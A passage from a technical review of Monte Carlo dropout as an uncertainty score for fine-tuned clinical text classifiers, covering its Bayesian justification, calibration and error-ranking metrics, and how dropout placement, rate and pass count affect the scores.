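| 10 | 1.82 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The exact uncertainty falls by a factor of more than 20 between the first row and the last, while the dropout spread doubles. The same model can cover all four diseases, so this mismatch also affects how patients are ranked by uncertainty. MC dropout would rate the prediction for the disease with one patient as the least uncertain of the four.

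A real network has many weights that carry overlapping evidence, which reduces the spread. If 100 identical inputs contribute equally to the two-day prediction, dropping about ten of them at random changes it little, and the spread falls to about 0.07, whether the model has seen one patient or a thousand. In this example, the spread measures how much a prediction depends on a few parts of the network. A classifier may well learn more redundant evidence for common diseases than for rare ones, in which case the passes would disagree more about the rare ones. That would be a useful side effect of training, but the Bayesian argument does not guarantee it.

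### How close is the approximation?

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) compared the dropout distribution with an exact posterior on a curve-fitting problem with ten weights. Ten weights allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ masks, so MC dropout spreads all its probability over 1,024 candidate curves. None of them was the true curve, so MC dropout gave it zero probability. This is a harsh test, because any method that uses a finite list of networks, such as an ensemble of five separately trained ones, would almost certainly fail it.

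Another of their points seems more serious. The candidates are always the fitted weights with some set to zero, whatever the true posterior looks like, and the probability of each mask depends only on the dropout rate. A mask does not become less likely even if the network makes terrible predictions on the training data with it. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that MC dropout is "essentially non-Bayesian".

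The KL divergence in the objective is also undefined, because the masked networks form a finite list and a bell-curve prior gives any finite list a probability of zero. Gal and Ghahramani's appendix replaces each point with an extremely narrow bell curve and ignores the resulting huge constant, since it does not affect the fitted weights. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) shows that this workaround is one of a class of limits that all lead to the same well-defined objective, called the quasi-KL divergence. Training with dropout therefore minimises this objective, not the distance to the posterior that the original argument used.

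### Notes unlike the training data

A clinic would most want to see high uncertainty when a note differs from everything in the training set. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that MC dropout cannot always provide this. In a network with one hidden layer and no dropout on its inputs, the variance between passes is a convex function of the input, so on a straight line between two inputs it never exceeds the larger of the values at the two ends. If such a network is confident about two groups of patients, it must also be confident about patients whose inputs lie between them. Close approximations to the exact Bayesian answer did show more uncertainty in such gaps.

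The same thing happens when a transformer has dropout only before its classification layer. The variance of each raw score is then a weighted sum of the squared numbers in the summary vector, so it is also a convex function of that vector. Deeper dropout is more flexible. Foong and colleagues proved that with two or more hidden layers, some setting of the weights can produce almost any pattern of uncertainty, but they found that training often failed to reach a good setting.

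Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested MC dropout in networks with two hidden layers on small regression problems, leaving a gap in the training data. They compared it with two Bayesian methods, one of them a Gaussian process. Both Bayesian methods became less certain inside the gap and beyond the edges of the data, while the spread of MC dropout's predictions stayed roughly constant. In a two-dimensional version, MC dropout's predictions were badly wrong in the region without data, but their variance was no higher there.

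The original paper had a more encouraging result. Gal and Ghahramani trained a dropout network on past carbon dioxide levels and used it to predict later ones. Its predictions were poor far from the training data, but its uncertainty there was large. One possible reason for the difference, based on their appendix, is that dropout uncertainty can grow with the size of the inputs, and later dates are larger numbers. Transformers rescale their vectors in every layer, so an unusual note will not necessarily produce larger numbers than a familiar one. These are all toy problems with one or two inputs, so they can't settle how a clinical classifier behaves.

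A more general reason to expect too little disagreement is that every mask perturbs the same trained network. Suppose the training data fit two diagnoses for a child's fever and rash, so that half of all fine-tuning runs would learn to label them Kawasaki disease and the other half scarlet fever. Each run learns only one answer, and most masked versions of the resulting network will give that same answer. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore expect MC dropout to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. Djupskås and colleagues got a pattern closer to the Bayesian one by combining dropout networks trained from different random starts, but this requires training several models.

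### Learning the dropout rate

Gal and colleagues accept the objection about growing datasets. They write that the dropout rate has to fall towards zero as data accumulate, and that a fixed rate makes the model degenerate as a representation of uncertainty. Their solution, Concrete Dropout, learns the rate along with the weights. Training cannot adjust an on/off mask in small steps, so they replace the mask with numbers between 0 and 1, mostly close to 0 or 1. They also restore a KL divergence term that is constant when the rate is fixed. This term pushes the rate towards one half, while the data push it towards zero.

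In their test on artificial data, the learned dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 with ten data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell as well. Learning the rates therefore lets uncertainty shrink as data grows, but not necessarily by the right amount. Osband and colleagues note that nothing guarantees how quickly the result approaches exact Bayesian inference. In the hospital example, giving each weight its own learned rate would reduce the rate for a disease with ten patients to about one in 80 million, because dropping the only useful weight would make the predictions so much worse. The spread would be 0.0002 days, compared with an exact uncertainty of 0.30 days. This single-weight example is extreme, but it shows that learning the rate can change the spread from too large to far too small.

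Concrete Dropout also learns one dropout rate per layer for all diagnoses, so it cannot directly increase the uncertainty estimate for rare ones. It requires a separate fine-tuning run.

### Treating the score as a heuristic

One can also set aside the Bayesian interpretation and test only whether wrong predictions get higher uncertainty scores. Foong and colleagues allow that an unreasonable prior and a poor approximation might together produce useful uncertainty that has little to do with the exact Bayesian answer. Djupskås and colleagues advise against reading the spread as epistemic uncertainty "without empirical validation", but say that more experiments are needed before rejecting the method. A prediction that changes when a tenth of the network's internal values are set to zero seems more likely to be wrong than one that stays the same under every dropout mask.

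This reply is reasonable, but accepting it removes the main reason to expect MC dropout to do better than an ordinary softmax score. Suppose dropout shifts the raw score of a yes/no classifier up or down by 0.4 for every patient, regardless of how familiar the case is. A probability of 0.50 will then move between 0.40 and 0.60, while a probability of 0.95 will move only between 0.93 and 0.97. The first patient's spread is about five times as large only because the sigmoid function is steepest in the middle. Ranking patients by between-pass variance would mark the first as less certain, but so would the ordinary probability from a single run. MC dropout is worth the extra passes only if it finds errors that the softmax score misses.

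## How is a confidence score tested against errors?

Researchers test a confidence score on labelled cases that the model did not see in training. They can check its *calibration*, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Among many predictions with a confidence of 0.80, for example, about 80% should be correct. They can also check its *error ranking*, which is whether wrong predictions have lower confidence than right ones. Error ranking matters more here because the purpose of MC dropout's extra passes is to find errors.

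Suppose two models each classify 1,000 patients' texts and get 900 right. Model X gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90. It is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of its predictions are correct, but a clinic with time to check 100 cases could only pick them at random. Model Y gives 0.99 to every correct prediction and 0.80 to every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, because its predictions with a confidence of 0.80 are never right, but the clinic could catch all 100 errors by checking the cases scored 0.80.

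Y is also much easier to repair. Anyone with some labelled cases could find that predictions scored 0.80 are wrong and change the score. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that a strictly increasing transformation of the confidences can change calibration but never the ranking. No such transformation can help X, because it gives right and wrong predictions the same score.

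Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a system that only filters out doubtful cases doesn't need calibration. Its developers can use labelled data to choose a cut-off, whatever scale the score uses. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability. For example, a clinician might act differently on a cancer probability of 0.91 than on one of 0.54 (*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*).

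### Checking the numbers

A *reliability diagram* shows calibration as a graph. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and plots each bin's accuracy (the share of its predictions that are correct) against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Model X has a single point, on the diagonal at 0.90. Model Y has two points, one at a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0, and the other at a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 1.

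*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of test cases, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. X has an ECE of zero. For Y, the 900 correct predictions contribute $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ and the 100 wrong ones contribute $0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.080$, which gives an ECE of 0.089.

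The *Brier score* needs no bins. It compares all the probabilities with the label, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if $k$ is the labelled diagnosis of case $i$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_{ik}-y_{ik}\right)^2$$

The earlier softmax output of 0.84 for psoriasis, 0.11 for chicken pox and 0.04 for dengue has a Brier score of 0.04 if the label is psoriasis and 1.50 if it is chicken pox. Lower scores are better. Some papers, including *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), also divide the score by the number of classes $K$. With 24 diseases, this makes the score 24 times lower, so the same predictions look better.

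*Negative log-likelihood* uses only the probability of the labelled diagnosis:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{i,y_i}$$

The same output scores 0.17 for a psoriasis label and 2.21 for chicken pox. The score has no upper limit, and Lane warns that a few wrong labels can therefore have a large effect. If a doctor records typhoid as dengue and the model gives dengue a probability of 0.0001, that case adds 9.2 to the sum, about as much as 53 correct psoriasis predictions at 0.84. One case can add at most 2 to the Brier sum.

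Both measures are *proper*, meaning that a model gets its best average result by outputting the true probabilities. But they mix calibration with ranking and accuracy. For example, if the Brier score is used to compare each prediction's confidence with whether that prediction is right, X scores 0.090 and Y 0.064, so Y is better despite its worse ECE. Lane describes how to split such a score into three terms. *Reliability* measures miscalibration, *resolution* measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and *uncertainty* depends here only on overall accuracy. The score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which is $0 - 0 + 0.090$ for X and $0.064 - 0.090 + 0.090$ for Y, whose resolution more than offsets its miscalibration.

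Calibration measures such as expected calibration error (ECE) apply only to scores that are probabilities. They work for the averaged confidence from MC dropout, but not for between-pass variance or mutual information, because a mutual information of 0.50 does not translate into an expected accuracy. Researchers can test those two scores only by how well they rank errors as more uncertain than correct predictions.

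A reported calibration error may also describe a different output from the one a reader expects. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, used 20 stochastic passes to classify brain MRI images. The abstract describes the MC dropout uncertainty as calibrated and gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.016 to 0.020, but those values are for the ordinary softmax after temperature scaling, a correction fitted on labelled data. The averaged MC dropout probabilities were underconfident, with an ECE of 0.070 for one network and 0.074 for the other. They were still useful for ranking images by uncertainty. Withholding the most uncertain 5% of images raised the first network's accuracy on the rest from 0.962 to 0.980, so that 5% contained about half of its errors.

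### Why a low calibration error can mislead

*JUCAL* (2026) notes that replacing every top probability with the classifier's overall accuracy turns any classifier into Model X. This brings the ECE to zero but removes all information about individual cases. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, observes that ECE remains widely used despite several papers arguing against it.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten equal-width bins, Model Y's two confidence values fall into separate bins and its ECE is 0.089. With four, both values fall into the bin from 0.75 to 1, which has an average confidence of 0.971 and an accuracy of 0.900, so the ECE drops to 0.071. Wider bins can lower ECE because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out.

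Narrow bins can instead overstate calibration error, because each contains too few cases. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and measured its ECE on 200 cases with 15 bins. Over a million repetitions, the measured ECE was systematically large, although the true error was zero. The 240 test texts of Symptom2Disease would have the same problem. Ten equally filled bins would hold 24 texts each, and in a bin where a perfectly calibrated model is right 80% of the time, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.065 between confidence and accuracy. With 24,000 test texts, the gap would be about 0.0065.

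This bias is worst for well-calibrated models, so a small test set can hide a real improvement or lead developers to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared recalibration methods on ten image classifiers. The method chosen using standard ECE matched the one chosen using their best estimate of the true calibration error for only three of the ten, while their own measure led to the matching choice for seven. They recommend bins with equal numbers of cases over bins of equal width. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an optimal number of bins that grows with the cube root of the test set's size, so a test set 1,000 times larger would justify only ten times as many bins.

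Calibration is harder to measure when there are many diagnoses. Standard ECE uses only the top probability, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities of the second and third diagnoses are sensible. Binning the whole list of probabilities is impractical, because even in steps of 0.1 there are over 92 million ways to divide them among 24 diseases. *Class-wise* ECE is a compromise that compares each disease's probability with how often that disease occurs, then averages over diseases. With 363 outpatient diagnoses, however, most probabilities are close to zero, and so are most of the gaps. If a model gives a rare disease a probability of 0.001 when the true frequency is 0.01, it is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only 0.009 to that disease's error. Lane reports a recommendation to leave out very small probabilities when there are more than 100 classes.

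The overall ECE can also be low when a model is badly calibrated for one disease. Suppose a model predicts dengue for 900 patients and typhoid for 100, always with a confidence of 0.80. It is right about 765 of the dengue predictions and 35 of the typhoid ones. Overall, 800 of the 1,000 predictions are correct, so the ECE is zero. Calculating the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each predicted disease gives 0.05 for dengue and 0.45 for typhoid. For a disease with only a handful of test cases, the gap would mostly reflect chance, and the only good solution is to collect more cases.

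### Checking the order

The usual measure of ranking is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC) for error detection. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. If $u_i$ is the uncertainty of case $i$, $E$ the set of errors and $C$ the set of correct predictions, then

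$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|E|\,|C|}\sum_{i\in E}\sum_{j\in C}\left(\mathbf{1}[u_i>u_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[u_i=u_j]\right)$$

In the example, there are $100 \times 900 = 90{,}000$ pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. X gives both predictions in every pair the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as a random score. Y orders every pair correctly, so its AUROC is 1, and it would still be 1 if all of Y's confidences were a thousand times smaller. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses a similar case to show that AUROC does not measure calibration.

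Many medical papers report a different AUROC, which measures how well the model separates patients with a disease from patients without it. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.894, averaged over six diagnostic categories, for a transformer that classifies orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. This figure measures the quality of the diagnoses but does not directly measure whether the model is less confident when it makes a mistake.

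AUROC for error detection also has a weakness, since it doesn't account for how many errors the model makes. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its score has an AUROC of 0.80. If the 50 most uncertain predictions, all originally correct, become wrong, accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, but the AUROC rises to 0.90 because the new errors are easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues warn that MC dropout can benefit in this way if its predictions differ from those of the ordinary run.

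ECE and AUROC can rank real systems differently, as they do X and Y. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* compared several methods on published case reports, using generative models rather than fine-tuned classifiers. A method based on repeated answers had a better ECE than one based on a small trained network (0.187 against 0.278) but a worse AUROC for finding errors (0.584 against 0.883). A reader who chose between them by ECE would pick the method that is barely better than chance at finding errors.

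### Errors among the cases the model keeps

A *risk-coverage curve* shows how the error rate changes as a model answers more cases, starting with the least uncertain. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *risk* is the error rate among them. This is closer to how a clinic would use the score. For Model Y, risk stays at zero up to 90% coverage and then climbs to 10%. For Model X, the expected risk is 10% at every coverage.

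Some studies report only one point on this curve. Ali and colleagues raised accuracy from 71.5% to 84.4% on 5,000 records by accepting only 72.3% of the predictions and referring the rest. It follows that the referred records contained about 60% of all the errors, whereas random referral would have caught 28%. This is a real benefit, but a single point does not show how many errors would be caught if the clinic could review only 10% of cases. The system also combined confidence with checks on the symptoms and the language of the note, so the improvement may not be due to the confidence score alone.

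The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) averages the risk over all coverages, and lower is better. A random score has an expected AURC equal to the model's error rate, which is 0.100 in the example. A perfect ranking does not reach zero, because the model must eventually answer the cases it gets wrong. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) gives the best possible area for a model with error rate $r$ on $n$ cases:

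$$\text{AURC}^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{rn}\frac{i}{n(1-r)+i} \;\approx\; r+(1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

For 100 errors in 1,000 cases, the best possible area is 0.0052, which is Model Y's AURC. Jaeger and colleagues leave out the first $r$ in the final form of the formula they print, so it would put even Model Y's perfect ranking 0.10 above the best possible area.

Raw areas are hard to compare between tasks because an accurate model gets a low AURC even with a useless score. *Excess area* subtracts the best possible area, $\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*$, to remove this advantage. The *normalised area* rescales the result so that random referral gets 0 and perfect referral gets 1:

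$$\text{AURC}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AURC}^*-\text{AURC}_{\text{random}}}$$

A negative value means that the clinic would do better by referring cases at random. The two models have these results:

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.089 |
| AUROC for error detection | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| Excess area | 0.095 | 0 |
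| Normalised area | 0 | 1 |

Excess area still depends partly on the model's accuracy. A random score has an excess area of about 0.04 if the model is 96% accurate and 0.36 if it is 46% accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* reports excess areas of 0.0037 for its best method and 0.1096 for its softmax baseline, which have roughly these accuracies. The paper attributes this thirtyfold difference to ranking alone, but the gap in accuracy would produce a ninefold difference even if both scores were random. Excess area therefore exaggerates the best method's lead, though that method does rank errors better, with an AUROC of 0.923 against 0.760 for the baseline.

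AURC also gives great weight to a few confident errors. An error at the top of the list counts at every coverage, including the lowest, where the model has answered so few cases that one error makes the risk very high. Consider three rankings of 100 errors among 1,000 cases:

| Ranking, from most to least confident | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| All correct predictions, then all errors | 1.00 | 0.0052 |
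| 891 correct, 100 errors, 9 correct | 0.99 | 0.0062 |
| 1 error, 900 correct, 99 errors | 0.99 | 0.0126 |

Moving a single error to the top of the confidence ranking more than doubles the AURC but barely changes the AUROC. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* uses excess area as its main measure because it emphasises confident errors, and two scores with the same AUROC can have different numbers of them. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider AURC's emphasis on these errors excessive. On a set of small photographs, MC dropout's entropy had a better AURC than a competing score with higher accuracy and better ranking, because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.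 Two years earlier, three of the same researchers had recommended AURC as the main measure in the paper by Jaeger and colleagues.

For clinical text, the objection seems stronger than the defence. If some of the most confident "errors" are cases where the doctor entered the wrong code, AURC will depend heavily on them. Traub and colleagues propose counting undetected errors as a share of all cases instead of answered cases. If $A$ is the accuracy, the area under the resulting curve is

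$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,A\,(1-A)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-A)^2$$

so it always improves when either ranking or accuracy improves and the other stays the same. It gives the last two rankings in the table the same value, 0.0059. The choice matters in practice. On five of six image datasets, switching from AURC to this measure changed which of 13 scores were in the top three.

Vazhentsev and colleagues use the normalised area on clinical text, but mainly for the half of the curve where the model answers at least 50% of cases, because few clinics could review more than half of their cases by hand. This choice also reduces the problem of confident errors, since an error at the top of the confidence ranking then counts no more than one in the middle.

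### Averages and correlations

Some studies instead report that wrong predictions had higher average uncertainty than correct ones. This is much weaker evidence, because a few extreme cases can determine an average. Suppose a classifier makes 900 correct predictions, all with an uncertainty of 0.10, and 100 errors, ten with an uncertainty of 0.90 and 90 with 0.05. The average uncertainty is higher for errors (0.135) than for correct predictions (0.10). Yet 90% of the errors have lower uncertainty than every correct prediction, so the AUROC is 0.10, far worse than chance.

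A statistically significant result can still have little practical value. In a test set of 100,000 cases with 10,000 errors, an AUROC of 0.51 would be more than three standard errors above chance, but a clinic would hardly notice the difference.

A correlation between uncertainty and error is hard to interpret because it depends on how common errors are. Suppose uncertainty follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong predictions, with a mean one standard deviation higher for the wrong ones. The AUROC is 0.76 at any error rate, but the correlation is 0.45 if half of the predictions are wrong, 0.29 if 10% are wrong and 0.10 if 1% are wrong. The same uncertainty score would therefore look weaker in a more accurate classifier. Correlating each disease's average uncertainty with its error rate is even less informative. A strong correlation could mean only that the model is less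 certain about hard diseases, and the score might still be useless for telling which of 50 lupus predictions are wrong.

### What a study has to report

Before anyone can say that a score tracks errors, a study should report at least the following:

1. The number of test cases and errors, the source of the labels, and which run supplied the predictions. The number of errors largely determines the precision. With 20 errors among 240 texts, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.88.
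2. The formula for each score, and whether a high value means more or less uncertainty.
3. The AUROC for detecting errors, clearly distinguished from the AUROC for diagnosing disease.
4. The accuracy and the full risk-coverage curve. If the study also gives an area, it should state which version it used and over what range of coverage. Results from several rounds of training and testing also need an explanation of how the researchers combined them. In a study of cervical smear images, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that pooling all the predictions can give a quite different area from averaging the areas of each round.
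5. The same measures for the ordinary softmax score, on the same errors, to show whether the extra passes helped.
6. How much the results vary between training runs and between samples of patients. Sharma trained each network five times. Two runs of one network had the same accuracy, 0.9649, but their AURCs were 0.0027 and 0.0204. On one of the anxiety datasets, with 202 people, Vazhentsev and colleagues found an average normalised area of 0.02 for mutual information, with a standard deviation of 0.37 over five models.
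7. How the researchers separated training from test data. Sharma first got an accuracy of 98.9%, then found near-identical images on both sides of the split. Clinical notes carry a similar risk, since the outpatient dataset has about eight visits per patient. All of a patient's notes should be on the same side.
8. Calibration, if clinicians will see the confidence as a number. The study should give the number and type of bins, and separate results for any disease where a false sense of certainty would be dangerous.

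## Which settings change the scores in a fine-tuned transformer?

MC dropout scores depend on which dropout layers are active, what fraction of activations they drop and how many passes the software runs. Two hospitals using the same fine-tuned model with different settings could therefore refer different patients' notes for review. The scores also depend on choices developers made during fine-tuning, usually to improve accuracy rather than uncertainty estimates.

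### Where dropout is active

The main evidence on which dropout layers to keep active comes from a 2021 study by Shelmanov and colleagues. They fine-tuned ELECTRA, a successor to BERT with 37 dropout layers in its body, and the smaller DistilBERT. The tasks were to classify sentences as positive or negative, detect whether two sentences meant the same thing, and classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. They ran each text through the model 20 times at a dropout rate of 0.1, with either all dropout layers active or only the last one, just before the classification layer. The table shows ELECTRA's AUROC for error detection, with the softmax result as a percentage and the MC dropout results as changes from it.

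| Active dropout layers | Score | Sentiment | Paraphrase | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Softmax | 79.7 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| All | Averaged confidence | +3.2 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| All | Between-pass variance | +4.7 | +7.2 | +2.9 |
| All | Mutual information | +5.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Last only | Averaged confidence | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Last only | Between-pass variance | −1.9 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
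| Last only | Mutual information | −5.0 | −5.6 | −3.9 |

DistilBERT showed the same pattern, but its largest gain was only 2.4 points.

A likely explanation is that with only the last dropout layer active, the network computes the summary vector once and every pass perturbs that same vector, so the passes don't show whether the network could have represented the text differently. Averaged confidence ranks the texts almost exactly as the softmax score does, while the spread partly reflects the size of the numbers in the summary vector. This is a concern for CLIN-LLM, which has dropout in its classification head. The result may not hold for every network, though, since Gillis and Trappenberg cite work in which last-layer dropout improved on softmax.

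Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test on the same three tasks in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, training each model six times. They activated every dropout layer because of the 2021 result. For ELECTRA, ranking predictions by between-pass variance instead of softmax reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by 37% for paraphrases, 28% for sentiment and 10% for grammar. The paraphrase figure is the least certain because the softmax area for that task had a mean of 22.3 and a standard deviation of 8.1 across the six runs, so a few bad runs may account for much of the gain.

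In their later comparison on clinical text, Vazhentsev and colleagues again activated every dropout layer, citing the 2021 paper as the reason. Their clinical results therefore depend on a placement test that used short, general English texts. Little work has revisited where to place dropout. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026), which varies the placement in 19 transformers, notes that most earlier studies did not isolate this variable.

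*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) used dropout to make a Llama model artificially uncertain, then trained small classifiers to recognise that uncertainty. Dropout worked better in the attention layers than in the feed-forward layers. This is mildly encouraging for ModernBERT, which has dropout only at the output of the attention step, but the experiment used a generative model and did not test MC dropout.

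### The dropout rate

Software can use a different dropout rate for prediction than developers used in training. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs $h_i$ by weights $w_i$ and adds up the results. With the usual rescaling, dropout at rate $r$ leaves the expected total unchanged and gives it a variance of

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2$$

Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.3 roughly doubles the standard deviation of the noise, and raising it to 0.5 triples it. With only one dropout layer, the noise in the raw scores would grow by the same factor for every text, and the ranking of texts might change little. In a transformer with dozens of dropout layers, the noise accumulates, and the predictions get worse because later layers receive more distorted inputs than they did in training.

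Shelmanov and colleagues report that dropout rates above 0.1 weakened error detection for this reason, but give no figures. In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of prediction-time rates on a fine-tuned BERT. A uniform rate of 0.1 gave an average ECE of 0.101 over three general language tasks, slightly better than the 0.107 of an ordinary run. Rates of 0.2 in the attention layers and 0.3 in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, gave an average of 0.116.

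A higher dropout rate lowers the averaged confidence. In a yes/no classifier, a raw score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95. If dropout adds Gaussian noise to that score with a standard deviation of 1, the average probability over many passes is about 0.93, and with a standard deviation of 3 it is about 0.80. The lower confidence improves calibration in an overconfident model but worsens it in an underconfident one.

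In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, Keerthana and Hussain (2026) show how strong the effect can be on tabular data. They trained a small network to sort patient records into five groups using 12 features, such as haemoglobin and family history. They could not establish whether the 1,000 records came from real patients, and they do not make clear whether they retrained the network for each dropout rate.

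| Dropout rate | Accuracy | Average mutual information | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.3% | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 | 93.3% | 0.136 | 0.067 |
| 0.3 | 93.3% | 0.158 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 0.238 | 0.138 |

Mutual information more than tripled when the dropout rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5, while accuracy stayed the same. A clinic that referred every patient whose prediction exceeded a fixed mutual information cut-off would refer many more patients at the higher rate. Any cut-off has to be reset when the dropout rate changes.

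At the study's main dropout rate of 0.3, the ECE was 0.076. This was worse than the same network with dropout off (0.050) and all four classical methods the study tested (0.024 to 0.066). Most of this error is underconfidence, since the average confidence was about 0.86, 0.07 below the accuracy of 0.93. A correction fitted on labelled data could probably remove much of it without affecting the ranking.

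### The number of passes

More passes reduce the random error in a score but cannot correct a poor approximation. If the probability of a diagnosis has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between passes, its average over $T$ independent passes has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the error takes four times as many passes.

The between-pass variance is harder to estimate. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, its relative standard error is $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$. Mutual information has a bias as well, because the average of a few passes tends to lie closer to those passes than the true average does. For small differences between passes, a second-order approximation gives

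$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{BALD}}] \approx \left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right) I$$

where $I$ is the value with unlimited passes. The table assumes $\sigma = 0.3$.

| Passes | Standard error of averaged probability | Relative error of variance | Shortfall in mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 71% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 47% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 32% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 14% | 1% |

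These errors matter most when the passes disagree strongly. In case B above, three of the five passes favoured psoriasis and two favoured chicken pox. If each new pass has a 60% chance of favouring psoriasis, averaging five passes will rank chicken pox first 32% of the time, compared with 13% for 20 passes and about 1% for 100.

Ranking a whole set of patients needs fewer passes. Suppose the between-pass variance would have an AUROC of 0.80 with unlimited passes, and a patient one standard deviation above average has 2.7 times the typical variance. Random error would reduce the AUROC to about 0.75 with five passes and 0.79 with 20, and going from 20 to 100 would add only about 0.01. The 20 passes that most of these studies use therefore seem adequate for comparing scores, but if a clinic used a fixed cut-off, some patients would cross it from one calculation to the next.

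Keerthana and Hussain tested between 10 and 200 passes and concluded that the scores stabilise within 50 to 100. Their average entropy was 0.507 with 10 passes and 0.525 with 200, a difference close to the shortfall that the formula predicts. But these are averages over 150 test patients. If the random errors are independent between patients, a single patient's entropy would be about 12 times noisier, with a standard error of about 0.06 at 100 passes. The diagnoses had not completely settled by then either, since accuracy fell from 93.3% at 100 passes to 92.7% at 200, a difference of one patient.

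Stable scores can still be poor at finding errors. The network misclassified ten test patients, and six of them were in the most uncertain third. Chance alone would put at least six there about 7% of the time. Three of the other four errors were in the least uncertain third. The paper presents its AURC of 0.0662 as evidence that the score works, but random referral would be expected to give almost the same value, 0.0667. Ten errors are too few to show whether the score ranks patients usefully.

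### What the passes cost

Shelmanov and colleagues timed ELECTRA on the sentiment test set. An ordinary run took 3.07 seconds, and 20 passes with every dropout layer active took 65.5 seconds. Resampling only the last layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, took 3.17 seconds but did not improve error detection.

One method tries to improve Monte Carlo dropout by favouring dropout masks that keep weakly correlated activations, so that the forward passes differ more. It took 3.33 seconds and raised the AUROC by up to 3.2 points for sentiment and 2.1 for paraphrases, but it did not help with grammar. The gains also varied widely between runs.

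A compromise would be to resample dropout only in the last few transformer layers. Running the first nine of 12 layers once and the last three 20 times would take about as much computation as six ordinary runs. Neither Shelmanov and colleagues nor the 2022 follow-up tested this.

Whether a twentyfold increase in computing time matters depends on the workload. Keerthana and Hussain ran 100 passes over all 150 patients in 48 milliseconds because their network has only 12,165 weights. At ELECTRA's speed on short sentences, an ordinary run over the nine million outpatient visits would take about nine hours, and MC dropout would take about eight days. Real notes are longer, so both would take more time. A hospital could run the extra passes only on notes with a low softmax score, but it would then miss errors with high softmax scores.

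### Training choices

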